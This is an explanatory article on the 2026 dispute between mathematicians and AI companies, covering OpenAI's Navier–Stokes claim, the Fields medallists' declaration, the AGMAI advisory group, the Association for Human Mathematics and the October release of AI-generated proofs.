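# The backlash against the Association for Human Mathematics' October 2026 statement on OpenAI's results

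## Background: the Association and its quarrel with AI companies

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) is a group of mathematicians that formed in September 2026 to defend mathematics as human work against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published a repository of more than 700 files, including manuscripts that offer an AI model's solutions to a number of prominent mathematical problems. The AHM responded the next day with four short paragraphs on its *Statements* page (2026), rejecting OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics and urging mathematicians to stop working with the company.

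Critics of the October statement called it arrogant, compared the AHM to a guild, and argued that mathematicians who live on taxpayers' money do not own mathematics. Many mathematicians were angry with OpenAI that autumn, and their complaints predated the statement. Both disputes are about what a proof is for and who is responsible for it.

### Open problems, proofs and Lean

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered. A few are famous enough to carry prize money. Many are conjectures, statements that somebody believed but could not prove, and some of these have gone years without anyone seriously trying to solve them. The Washington Post pointed out in an August 2026 report, *This may be the first academic profession*, that this neglect gives language models an opportunity, because they can try new arguments on questions that people have already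 written down.

Mathematicians settle an open problem with a proof, a complete chain of logical steps from agreed starting points to the conclusion. A disproof can be quicker, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models, which the company used itself but had not released to the public, found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about arrangements of dots on an infinite sheet of paper. It used a technique from algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety, said at the time that he would have accepted the result into any journal.

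Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why something is true. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) calls the expansion of human understanding the discipline's primary goal. An episode from August illustrates this view. OpenAI had released ten AI-generated results, including an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite representation can approximate. The example bridged a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, from 2016 and 2019. Kun and Thom quickly wrote a follow-up that simplified and built on the finding. Thom thought the AI had solved the problem cleverly, but that the new concepts emerged only when people engaged with the proof.

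Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI who helped organise a meeting of about 40 colleagues at the company's offices that month, also said that mathematics is interesting only to the extent that mathematicians learn from it. Most people on both sides agree that understanding matters, but they disagree about what happens to it when machines produce proofs faster than anyone can read them.

Mathematicians absorb new results through a slow routine. They discuss new ideas in seminars, send drafts to specialists, post a preprint (a public version that no journal has yet reviewed), and then submit the paper to a journal, where referees examine it. The people named on the paper take responsibility for it throughout by answering questions, repairing gaps and crediting the earlier work they relied on.

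During 2026 some people working with AI began to skip these steps. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced a construction in a 668-dimensional space by posting about 24,000 plus and minus signs on X. Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about network flows and kept prompting it when it failed. It eventually found a counterexample, which he checked and, he said, posted while watching a film with friends. The mathematician David Bessis wondered who would have an incentive to sort out the mess afterwards. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped to prepare a human-written version of the unit distance result, said the field has no norms yet for results that arrive this way.

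Lean offers a partial remedy. It is a computer language and accompanying program that let an author write a proof so that a machine can check every step. If a file passes, each line follows from what came before, and readers don't have to rely on a referee to confirm this. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the original problem, so a person has to read the definitions and decide. Nor does it check whether the idea is new, whose idea it was, or whether anybody will learn from it. Lean files are long and pedantic, unlike the papers mathematicians write for each other. Wood found the models' ordinary prose little better as a guide, because it explains the easy parts of an argument at too much length and the hard parts too briefly.

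Such worries had already led to the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics in June, which more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed by August. According to Scientific American, its drafters feared that errors in AI-generated proofs would be hard to spot, whereas anyone with the expertise can verify a proof written by a person. Checking proofs in Lean addresses much of the fear about errors, but it doesn't ensure that people who circulate AI-assisted work cite their predecessors properly, which the declaration also demands. In September the argument turned to citation.

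### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The open problem asked whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point at which some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one, but pays only after the solution has been published, other mathematicians have scrutinized it and a waiting period has passed.

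On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, still in training, had solved the problem. The proof shows that an initially smooth fluid can develop a singularity when a force acts on it. According to the company's account, as relayed in *¿Por qué arruinarías tu carrera?* (Parolari, 2026), OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on the problem. The agents could message one another, consult a stored copy of the internet and run code. The successful group, which grew to about 10,000 agents, started on 1 September and had the result on the 5th, after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages while working on this one problem.

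The quarrel over credit broke out at the same time. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on related problems for about a year with Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician. Buckmaster says that on 15 August they reached important results about the Boussinesq and Euler equations, which also describe fluids, using Anthropic's model Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. He says they verified one of those results in Lean a week later. Rumours then spread, and Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up their approach after hearing about it. He also says that when he warned Bubeck that he would make the dispute public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career.

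OpenAI rejects the accusation and "denies any ties to other research", Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The company does acknowledge the rumours. Parolari recounted that it heard on 1 September that two Millennium Problems might have been solved, tried its new model on all those still open, and later learned that some of the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster.

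These dates fit either version. OpenAI could have benefited from a rumour alone, without seeing anyone's proof, because a rumour suggests that a problem is within reach of a company with enough computing power. Private records would be needed to show whether it had more than a rumour to go on. Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, called the credit "murky" on the day of the announcement. The check in Lean shows that the proof is correct, but not where the idea came from.

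### The Association's case and its commitments

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) introduced itself on 12 September, four days after OpenAI's announcement, on *Proofs and Prompts*, a website that publishes mathematicians' writing about AI. The site had received the text on 11 September, the same day that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao (2026), issued a joint declaration on mathematics and AI. The founders did not mention OpenAI or Navier–Stokes. The dispute may have led them to introduce the association sooner, but nothing in their text indicates that it was the cause.

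The founders said their main goal was to protect mathematics and its practitioners "from the jaws of AI companies", whose conduct they called increasingly destructive to the discipline, the environment and society. Their practical programme is milder than this language. Working groups are to draft policies, especially on teaching, hiring and journals, and the founders invited editors whose journals were filling up with AI-generated submissions to help them find solutions. They also urged people who expect corporate AI to become a democratising force in mathematics to look around, talk to their colleagues and think again.

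The Association for Human Mathematics argues on its home page that mathematical progress requires human expertise, which people acquire by writing and thinking carefully. If machines both produce and consume mathematics, it says, people stop doing the work that makes them experts, and the field loses its foundations. Students are affected first, because they lose the chance to gain the deep understanding that the profession expects of them. The Association also says that AI companies do not share mathematicians' goals and chose mathematics to advertise their products, whatever the consequences for the discipline. It concludes that mathematicians have an obligation to act.

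The claim about expertise is a prediction, and the group gives no figures to support it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described a similar possibility in "The End of Mathematics", a talk at OpenAI's August meeting, in which he sketched a future where AI produces so much research that there is little reason to keep human experts. Litt thought that extreme outcome unlikely and concluded that mathematicians must adapt, which is a different response from refusing to deal with the companies. The claim about motives has partial support from Drew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who attended the same meeting. He believes that some AI companies concentrate on mathematics because it stands in for almost any activity that needs a lot of intelligence. That would make mathematics a showcase, as the AHM says, but it would not show that the companies are indifferent to what happens to the field.

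Membership is free and public. The September announcement invited "anyone" to join, but the Association's *Members* page limits membership to people in the mathematical research community "at the graduate level and higher", which excludes most amateurs, schoolteachers and undergraduates.

Members make two commitments and agree to tell their collaborators about them. The first is not to work with commercial AI companies by providing "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity". The founding announcement described this as not working for AI companies, but the longer wording also covers unpaid advice. The second is not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI models, including papers, books, referee reports, lecture notes and teaching materials.

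Neither promise forbids members to use AI in research. A member could ask a chatbot for a counterexample, check it and write the paper in their own words without breaking the rules. Members can also choose to join what the AHM calls its AI-free caucus, whose members promise not to prompt AI tools when they look for proofs, explore examples or pose research questions. Of the 808 members in one version of the public list, 532 belonged to the caucus, so roughly a third had kept the option of using AI in their research.

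### Who speaks for the group

The founders say that mathematicians at all career stages run the AHM collectively. Its main texts were published without personal names. The September announcement came from the "AHM communications group", and the October statement is signed by the Association's "Communications Working Group". Neither text mentions a members' vote or any other form of approval. The several hundred mathematicians who joined signed the commitments, but they did not necessarily endorse every sentence the communications group later wrote. The October statement is the Association's official position, but attributing its tone to individual members would require further evidence.

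### The backlash and the anger at OpenAI

Mathematicians were angry at OpenAI over how it used famous problems, how it published, and whether it treated Buckmaster and Alpöge fairly. Many of them had no part in the AHM. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, took the Fields medallists' declaration as a sign of growing alarm across the field. Some researchers chose to engage with the companies, including the nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer (2026) explained in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members take no pay and are independent of the AI laboratories. The backlash, by contrast, is criticism of the AHM for its October statement. A mathematician who thought OpenAI had behaved badly could still find the statement arrogant, and a columnist with no opinion about Navier–Stokes could ridicule it.

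News reports often conflated these things. On the French technology site Developpez.com, the article *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* said more than a thousand mathematicians had pledged not to use AI in their research, as though the optional commitment bound every member. It presented their revolt as a response to OpenAI's mass publication in October, although the AHM had announced itself more than three weeks earlier. It also wrongly called the Association for Human Mathematics an association of human mathematicians.

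## September 2026: the first arguments over how mathematicians should respond

Mathematicians had been arguing for almost four weeks about how to answer the AI companies when the AHM issued its October statement. Most of the argument was about the Fields medallists' declaration, which is better known than the AHM's statement. Several of the objections to the declaration also apply to the AHM, and one or two apply more to the AHM than to the declaration.

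### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published the declaration on 11 September 2026, and Tao posted the full text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Its central claim is that AI companies and mathematicians have "severely misaligned" goals, because the companies use famous problems as a benchmark while mathematicians use them to gain understanding. The medallists compare these problems to lighthouses, and say that solving one used to be a sure sign of new methods, which other people then discussed, simplified and eventually taught. They argue that if a company rushes out a solution without a proper write-up or citations, much of that work never happens, and that mass-produced "true/false" answers could ruin the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also wrote that AI could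 enhance genuine mathematical study. The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), and on 22 September Hairer put the number at nearly 8,000.

The medallists said that mathematicians, companies and society must deal with these issues urgently, but they didn't ask OpenAI for any particular change or ask signatories to do anything beyond signing. This may be partly because they worked quickly. The text grew out of about a week of discussion, and Tao regretted that there had been no time for the wider consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration.

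Tao's protest was surprising because he had spoken hopefully about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before. Howlett reported that Tao now called the video "that infamous advertisement" and complained that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. The declaration is therefore hard to dismiss as the work of people who had always disliked AI.

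### Nguyen: standards of proof have always changed

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who does AI research at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well". He has an obvious interest in the matter, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he says that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has kept changing, from geometric construction to symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs.

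Nguyen's best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof took decades and runs to thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. Mathematicians cite it anyway, and they routinely use other theorems they have never digested. In Nguyen's view, they therefore also add to their toolkit when they build on a machine-generated proof that a computer has formally verified. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and compares solving hard problems to finding longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge but is now done by satellite receivers, without anyone mourning the lost skill.

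Nguyen's historical argument is sound, but it is less convincing as an answer to the medallists, because the people who wrote those thousands of pages learned the subject and trained students while doing so. Nguyen expects "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI systems produce. The medallists feared that without mathematicians willing to do that work, the ideas would never properly enter the field. The comparison with longitude has a similar weakness. A satellite receiver gives navigators the position they need, but confirmation that a theorem is true is not enough for someone who wants to understand why. Nguyen also does not answer the complaints about citation and plagiarism.

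His argument is a stronger objection to the position of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) than to that of the medallists. The medallists mostly blamed the way companies use AI, while the AHM describes the tools themselves as "a fundamental threat to scientific practice and mathematical understanding". Anyone who holds that view has to explain why this change is worse than the arrival of computer-assisted proof. The history of proof has no bearing on the AHM's other grievances, about corporate influence and the environment.

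The economist Joshua Gans made a related point in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). He recalled that library readers used to find useful books by accident on the shelf next to the one they wanted. Libraries worried about losing this when people moved online, and for a time online catalogues offered a "look around" feature to replace it. Gans thought the week a Millennium Problem was solved should have been one of the most exciting in mathematics, but he found mathematicians worrying about how the solution had come about.

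### Pachter: the profession has neglected its own people

Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who worked in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years, replied the day after the declaration appeared. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), he agreed with the medallists about the companies but objected to their account of themselves, particularly the passage that calls students and ideas the profession's most precious resources and says that mathematicians nurture them "with great care". He also found it ironic that they complained of rushed announcements but admitted to rushing their own.

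Because the Navier–Stokes announcement seemed to have prompted the declaration, he looked at how the profession had treated people whose work underlies that problem or is close to it. Juliusz Schauder, after whom a basic tool for studying such equations is named, earned his doctorate in 1923, but antisemitism among mathematicians kept him out of university posts, so he taught in a high school. After the Nazis came to power, he asked colleagues around the world for help. Many declined, Princeton refused to invite him, and the Germans eventually murdered him. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in 1958 that the two-dimensional version of the equations always has a unique, lasting solution. The Fields Medal committee shortlisted her that year but chose two men. Karen Uhlenbeck, who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, heard while looking for jobs around 1970 that people did not hire women.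 Universities that wanted to hire her husband said nepotism rules prevented them from hiring her too, but years later she could not find those rules.

According to the committee records Pachter cites, the judges passed over Friedrich Hirzebruch because he was already doing well and Alexander Grothendieck because he could win later. This is good evidence that merit did not decide the outcome, but it does not explain why Ladyzhenskaya lost. The experiences of Uhlenbeck and Julia Robinson are more direct evidence. Pachter's old department kept Robinson, known for her work on Hilbert's tenth problem, from teaching mathematics for 35 years, also on the pretext of a nepotism rule. Together these examples seriously weaken the medallists' picture of a caring profession. They do not excuse AI companies, and Pachter did not offer them as an excuse.

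The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) set out to protect mathematics and its practitioners, so it can be asked the same question about whom the profession has protected so far. It has a better answer than the 25 prizewinners do, because mathematicians at all career stages run it and hiring and teaching were two of its first subjects. In its launch notice, it also appealed to people who had already been thinking about how to improve the current system. But if its policies deal only with AI, Pachter's complaint will fully apply to it.

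M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU, was dissatisfied with the declaration for almost the opposite reason to Nguyen's. In a reply that Proofs and Prompts printed below Nguyen's, he answered the central claim with "Well, of course". He wrote that corporations have commercial goals, and that mathematicians look naive when they complain that companies do not share theirs, especially after Tao and others spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI. He agreed that understanding matters more than the number of theorems. But universities rank postdocs by publication lists and departments count papers, he argued, so it would be strange to blame machines for getting very efficient at producing what academics reward. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to press for different rewards.

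Doğan's first complaint does not apply to the AHM, which treats the conflict of interest as a reason to act and has told its members what to do about it. The second was still unresolved in September. Working groups on hiring and journals could change how departments count papers, but they had only just started.

### Gowers: there is more than one way to be a mathematician

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, did not join the declaration's 25 signatories. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, began with a story that supports the declaration. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same is true of every higher power. He started with cubes, hoping to show that the gap between consecutive cubes is never itself a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125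 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61, and the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. By experimenting, he found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant sequence whose value is *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*). This did not prove the theorem, but when teachers later introduced difference sequences, he understood them far better than he otherwise would have. He offered this as an example of what people learn from problems they fail to solve.

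Gowers disagreed with the medallists' statement that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. He thinks mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that end, to those who want understanding and value problems as a way to reach it. He had described this range 25 years earlier in an essay, *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, and thinks the variety has been good for the field. Signing the statement would have meant telling a large share of his colleagues, and himself, that their mathematical temperament was wrong.

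The disagreement is narrow. Gowers accepted that mathematics faces a crisis and said he was not joining an opposing camp; he worried, among other things, that the community might become bitterly divided. He also disclosed that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, has had early access to some models, usually by a few days, and uses its paid "Pro" models for free, but that the company has never paid him. He pointed out that AI's success had hurt his own research. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models succeeded without those insights.

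This is the September objection that applies most directly to the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM). On its home page, the AHM claims to represent mathematicians who share its values, which allows that others may not. Its October statement drops that qualification and attributes "a particular vision of progress" to mathematicians. A problem-solver of Gowers's kind, glad to see an old question settled by any means, would not recognise that vision as their own.

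### AGMAI and the case for giving advice

On 21 September, four days after publishing his reasons for not signing, Gowers was named as a member of a new group that would advise AI companies. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced its formation in a guest post on Tao's blog. It was set up to advise the companies on their dealings with mathematics, including how to present and release results responsibly. The other members are François Charles of the École normale supérieure in Paris, Camillo De Lellis and the physicist Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard. Of the nine members, only Hairer was among the declaration's first 25 signatories.

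OpenAI first proposed an external advisory board. According to Hairer, the company was responding to the declaration when it approached some of the future members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, so the protest had led to at least a request for advice within ten days. The people OpenAI approached preferred a separate group and invited others to join, which the group's website says they did in agreement with the company. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), Wood said they had turned down the company's board because they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to be able to advise any company.

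OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the same day, reported that the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes result, in training only since 28 August, had since settled over 100 other old questions from most branches of mathematics. Its rapid progress had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. AGMAI's urgent first task was to advise the company on how to release these results, and it put a form online to collect colleagues' views. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that current AI output often includes plagiarism, explains ideas badly and leaves much of the scientific process undocumented, and that usually no person will take responsibility for it. She thought some of it could still advance mathematics.

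Suspicion of the group spread within a day. On 22 September, Hairer wrote of "a torrent of misinformation". He named no sceptics, but judging by his denials, people were suggesting that OpenAI had picked the members, paid them, took part in their conversations or could control what they said. He said that the company had not contacted all nine, that nobody else joins their discussions, and that they receive no money. The Institute for Advanced Study provides the technical, legal and communications support. He also said members had signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from what he called the obvious confidentiality requirements.

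Several facts help explain the suspicion that OpenAI had steered the group, though none is evidence that it did. OpenAI announced that it "is working with" the group, under a headline that was just the group's name. InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026) said in its headline that OpenAI had brought in an independent group to evaluate its results. The same article, relaying a report in The Verge, said that some mathematicians, including a member of AGMAI, had found the group's origins confusing. Outsiders also had to take much of the group's independence on trust, because part of what a company tells its advisers is confidential. A rule against payment for this work also does not cover favours such as the free access to models that Gowers had openly declared. The members promised to publish their recommendations, which gave colleagues a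 way to judge for themselves.

Before defending his decision, Hairer conceded that nine people could not represent a profession with such varied and strong opinions, and that whatever the group recommended would upset many colleagues. He also conceded that the companies could ignore the advice and would certainly try to spin it, using publicity operations far larger than anything mathematicians have.

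He joined anyway, chiefly because he did not see how mathematicians could complain about poor scholarship if they refused to answer when a company asked how to do better, even if the company might not be asking in good faith. He thought that refusing to talk to the laboratories on principle was an "ostrich" approach, and that it would give OpenAI an easy publicity victory by letting it portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. He had also signed a declaration saying that companies must urgently help to address these problems, and he felt it would be hypocritical to back away from the first chance to talk to one.

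Commenting below Hairer's post, Jérôme Buzzi wrote that if AI companies had the slightest interest in academic standards, they could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help meet them. He suggested that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and study what the new tools can do. His comment weakens Hairer's hope of improving how companies publish, but Hairer's argument about the right to complain holds even if OpenAI ignores the complaints.

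### Protest, advice and refusal

The medallists relied on their reputation, expecting a warning from the most honoured people in the field to reach both the public and those who control the technology. Signing takes almost no effort, which helps explain how thousands of people did it within days. A company can just as easily express concern and carry on as before. OpenAI's approach to AGMAI's future members suggests that it was listening, although asking for advice also takes little effort.

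AGMAI had the more modest and specific aim of advising on what a company releases, when, and with what explanation and credit to earlier work. Such advice can succeed even if OpenAI's goals never come to resemble those of mathematicians, as long as the company wants mathematicians to accept its results. The danger is that OpenAI could use the names of nine respected people while ignoring their advice.

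Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to work with AI companies. Howlett reported that work on the association was under way before the Navier–Stokes announcement. The association says that it strives "not to be complicit", and a member who keeps the promise achieves that part of its aim from the first day, however any company reacts.

Refusal looked less certain to put pressure on OpenAI. The company's model had just solved more than 100 open problems, so it might not need outside mathematicians' labour much. Losing their approval might matter more, since it had sought advisers. Mathematicians who refused to talk would also give up their say in how results appeared, and they would run the risk Hairer described, that the public would see them as luddites.

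A mathematician could sign the declaration and then either advise OpenAI or refuse to help it. Doing both was harder, because the AHM's commitments rule out even unpaid consultation, so a member could not have helped AGMAI advise OpenAI without breaking them. People who agreed on nearly every complaint about the company could therefore disagree about whether to advise it, which is the kind of division Gowers had hoped to avoid. AGMAI published its first recommendations on 29 September, a week before OpenAI released its results.

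## 6 and 7 October: what OpenAI released and what the Association said

OpenAI published its results in a public GitHub repository at 6 p.m. Eastern time on 6 October. In a brief announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company credited the internal model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. It called the results progress but didn't single out any as a breakthrough. It said it wanted them to "push the frontier of human knowledge" and that it was working to release the model responsibly.

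### The contents of the October release

Reports disagree about the size of the release because they count different things. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. Each family corresponds roughly to one open problem, so there were about two manuscripts per problem. Some proofs depend on theorems that the model wrote up separately. The repository also held Lean files and documentation, so the AHM's figure of "over 700 files" is if anything too low. A few later accounts give 719 manuscripts, probably because OpenAI withdrew three within two days.

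According to *On mass-produced math*, a 10 October analysis by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), OpenAI claimed that its model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27% (about 100). Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), wrote that the results either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them.

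OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It fully solved roughly 6% of them and made at least some progress on about 9%. Leech and colleagues called this "insanely impressive", although OpenAI had earlier reported a 45% success rate. They counted 90 of the results among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had produced that ranking. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model had done much more than refute conjectures with single examples.

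OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, whereas 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. Constantin reported that two results did not follow this procedure. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, and the other proves the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Problem, for a special class of objects called CM abelian varieties.

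A typical entry has a manuscript formatted as a research paper, a suggested citation, and a public version history. Many entries also have a Lean file, and ten include a summary of the model's reasoning.

The paper on the zeta function runs to 199 pages and is probably the best known. The zeros of this function, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the plane, at horizontal positions between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver that narrows further up the strip. The model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8. As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8). The full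 hypothesis, then still unproved, would reduce that to about *x*^(1/2).

A person edited this paper for readability, and Lean has verified the proof. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues thought it was unlikely to differ from the original problem.

Another entry deals with Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They could not extend the argument to fractions because nobody knew a suitable kind of formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's 62-page proof avoids that step, but it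 depends on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

OpenAI said that 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts had their main result formalised in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which relayed a report in The Verge. That is 42% of the manuscripts, but the share of problems with a checked solution may differ because many problems have more than one manuscript. The company warned that some of the other papers could contain errors and promised to fix them quickly. By 8 October it had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues considered that number of repairs normal for research at this level. They also pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed, across the whole release, that the formal statements matched the original problems.

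### AGMAI's recommendations

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, had already told companies how the group thought they should publish such work. It began by refusing to endorse the way OpenAI had obtained its results. AGMAI wrote that some companies were testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists could not use, and added, "we ask them to stop". Constantin quoted the group's reason, the risk of a "two-tier system" in which companies get ahead of everyone else in the field.

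In the rest of the document, AGMAI laid down three principles for companies that carry on. A company that produces significant results should release them responsibly and "as soon as possible". If no person understands them yet, the company must make sure that somebody eventually will, and help pay for the work. But mathematicians should lead that work, without direction from the company.

AGMAI received more than 600 replies to its online form about the results that OpenAI had announced in September without details. It said that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations for releasing results, but it did not make this claim specifically about its opening request to stop testing. A plurality can be less than half, and people who fill in a form within a few days are not a representative sample of the profession. Still, AGMAI's nine members had consulted several hundred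 colleagues before they published. The AHM's communications group did not mention any consultation when it issued the October statement eight days later.

AGMAI's detailed requests depended on whether anybody understood the result. It asked mathematicians who fully understand a paper and take responsibility for it to publish and present it in the usual way. It set separate conditions for papers that nobody yet understands, which make up most of the October release.

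| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced each idea, even if the model found it independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Write each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements | Published manuscripts in the form of papers, and promised clearer exposition in future |
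| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with citation blocks and all earlier versions |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result | Left the model unnamed, summarised its reasoning for ten results and gave an average for computing |
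| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly which ones are not formalised | Provided Lean proofs of the main result for 300 manuscripts |
| Explain how AI came to be used on each problem, how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of problems tried, about 4,000 |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, and let established non-profit bodies distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

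OpenAI came closest to meeting the conditions on formalisation and failed attempts. AGMAI had allowed for proofs that would take too long to formalise, so 300 Lean files in a first release is a serious effort. The figure of 4,000 is also valuable, because without it readers would have seen only the successes and might have thought the model almost never failed.

OpenAI did not meet the condition on hosting. It effectively admitted this by saying it was still looking for "community-hosted alternatives" that would meet AGMAI's guidelines. The condition matters because whoever controls a repository can change or remove papers, and mathematicians had only OpenAI's promise that it would keep every version public.

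OpenAI's disclosure of how the model had worked was also poor. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs, and objected that OpenAI's repository called short summaries of the model's attempts "reasoning traces". Lack of time may excuse a missing Lean proof, because formalising a long argument takes work, but it is a weaker excuse for missing prompts. If nearly every paper came from a single prompt, OpenAI already had the text and could have published it with the paper. Readers need the prompts to judge how much the model did by itself, since a prompt might suggest a method rather than only state the problem.

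Without reading the papers, it is harder to judge how well OpenAI met the conditions on citation and writing. AGMAI accepted that current models might not cite or explain as well as mathematicians do, but still expected companies to do their best before release. OpenAI's promise of improvement suggests it knew the papers fell short, but doesn't show by how much.

AGMAI's requests were in some tension. The group wanted companies to release results as soon as possible, but also to search the literature, rewrite proofs and find an independent host first. OpenAI published within a week. A slower release might have met more of the conditions, but it would have left mathematicians working on problems the company had already solved.

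After OpenAI released the files, AGMAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", a phrase Constantin quoted the next day. This fits AGMAI's principle that a company still has obligations after it puts the files online.

### The October statement and its factual claims

The AHM (2026) published its statement on 7 October. Tao reposted it on his blog that day as a guest post, noting that an AI tool had converted the file format. He had also run a guest post from AGMAI in September, so the repost is not evidence that he agreed with everything in the statement.

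The AHM began by saying that OpenAI was defending lawsuits over "illegal plagiarism, copyright infringement, and trademark dilution", but it named no cases. The copyright and trademark accusations match the best-known lawsuit, which The New York Times brought in December 2023. The reference to plagiarism is loosely worded, because plagiarism is an academic offence and American law does not treat it as a separate ground for a lawsuit. Lawsuits about a newspaper's articles are also not evidence of whether a proof about prime numbers is correct or whether the model borrowed the idea for it. The AHM could have made a more relevant complaint, since Wood, a member of AGMAI, had said in September that AI-generated mathematics often contains plagiarism, and AGMAI had made citation its first condition.

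"Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" is true in the sense that the AHM probably intended. OpenAI has never said that any outside body of mathematicians commissioned the work, and the one group advising the company had asked it to stop. But the sentence doesn't distinguish between solving the problems and publishing the solutions. AGMAI opposed OpenAI's solving the problems but, once OpenAI had the results, explicitly asked it to publish them. Mathematicians also publish open problems in the hope that somebody will solve them, and they rarely wait to be asked before trying. The lack of a request is therefore an objection only if there is some further reason, such as the harm that AGMAI feared from a two-tier system.

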